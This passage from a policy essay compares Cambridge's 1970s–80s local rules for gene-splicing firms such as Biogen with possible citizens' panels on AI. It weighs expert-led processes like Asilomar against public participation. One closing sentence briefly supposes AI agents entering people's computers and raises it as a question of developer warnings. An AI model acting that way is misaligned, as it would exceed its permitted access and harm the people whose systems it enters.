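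The universities therefore explain why these companies wanted to be in the Boston area, and the rules help explain why they chose Cambridge over its neighbours. The Observer's version of the claim is too strong, because the Genetics Institute did not seek regulation. It did learn, however, that it could face longer delays in an unregulated city than in a regulated one.

Cambridge's rules were also less settled than the story suggests. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them, which came to light when Biogen wrote to the city. McKibben's *The Gene-Splicers Return* (1980) reports that in October 1980 the company's lawyer praised Cambridge's "degree of predictability", while executives hinted that they could take about 100 jobs elsewhere. Within weeks the council had recalled the review board to write rules for manufacturing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge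 Style* (1980).

The council passed a new ordinance by eight votes to one in April 1981. The ordinance made companies pay for health monitoring and inspections, but Biogen avoided the annual permit reviews that might have closed its plant after the company had spent millions of dollars.

Lenders later gave companies another reason to like local rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that construction lenders worried about permits and sewer access years ahead. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had their own rules. The industry's trade group had promoted a model ordinance that left decisions to local health boards instead of public hearings, so companies evidently valued certainty more than public participation.

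AI data centres are expensive and hard to move, so stable rules could reassure their lenders too. But a city has less power over AI than Cambridge had over gene splicing. If it blocks a data centre, the company can train the same model somewhere else. A citizens' panel on AI would need a state or national government to enforce its advice.

### Whether experts narrow the question too much

Science for the People, the activist group that wanted to extend the 1974 moratorium, told the scientists at Asilomar that the public needed to take part in decisions about their research. Blue and Hogan extend this criticism to the 2017 AI principles. They argue that meetings modelled on Asilomar let the organisers set the agenda and limit the public's part in making policy, and that the AI version also strengthens industry's control. If experts define the problem as one of safe technique, they are the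 obvious people to solve it, and nobody has to ask who wants the technology or who will profit from it.

Vermeer gives the usual reply that scientists could agree in the 1970s because they kept to technical questions. Later debates about editing human embryos raised ethical questions that more people cared about, and consensus was much harder to reach. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, despite existing rules and public warnings. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. But Vermeer notes that embryo editing also involved more people and larger commercial interests, so including ethical questions may not be the main reason restraint failed.

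The Cambridge board's example suggests that the critics and the defenders are each partly right. The board brought more people into the decision but kept the question narrow, declaring the "philosophical issues" outside its task. Its members still reached a unanimous decision, so opening the process to the public need not prevent agreement.

The residents also raised practical matters that molecular biologists had overlooked. In December 1980 the recalled board found that many buildings near Biogen's site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it, but the technician who used the sink in 1982 showed that the board's concern was justified.

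A citizens' panel on AI could do similar work on a limited question, such as when a developer must warn people whose computers its agents have entered. It would be less suited to deciding whether companies should build superintelligence. An elected legislature should make that decision, because voters can remove its members.
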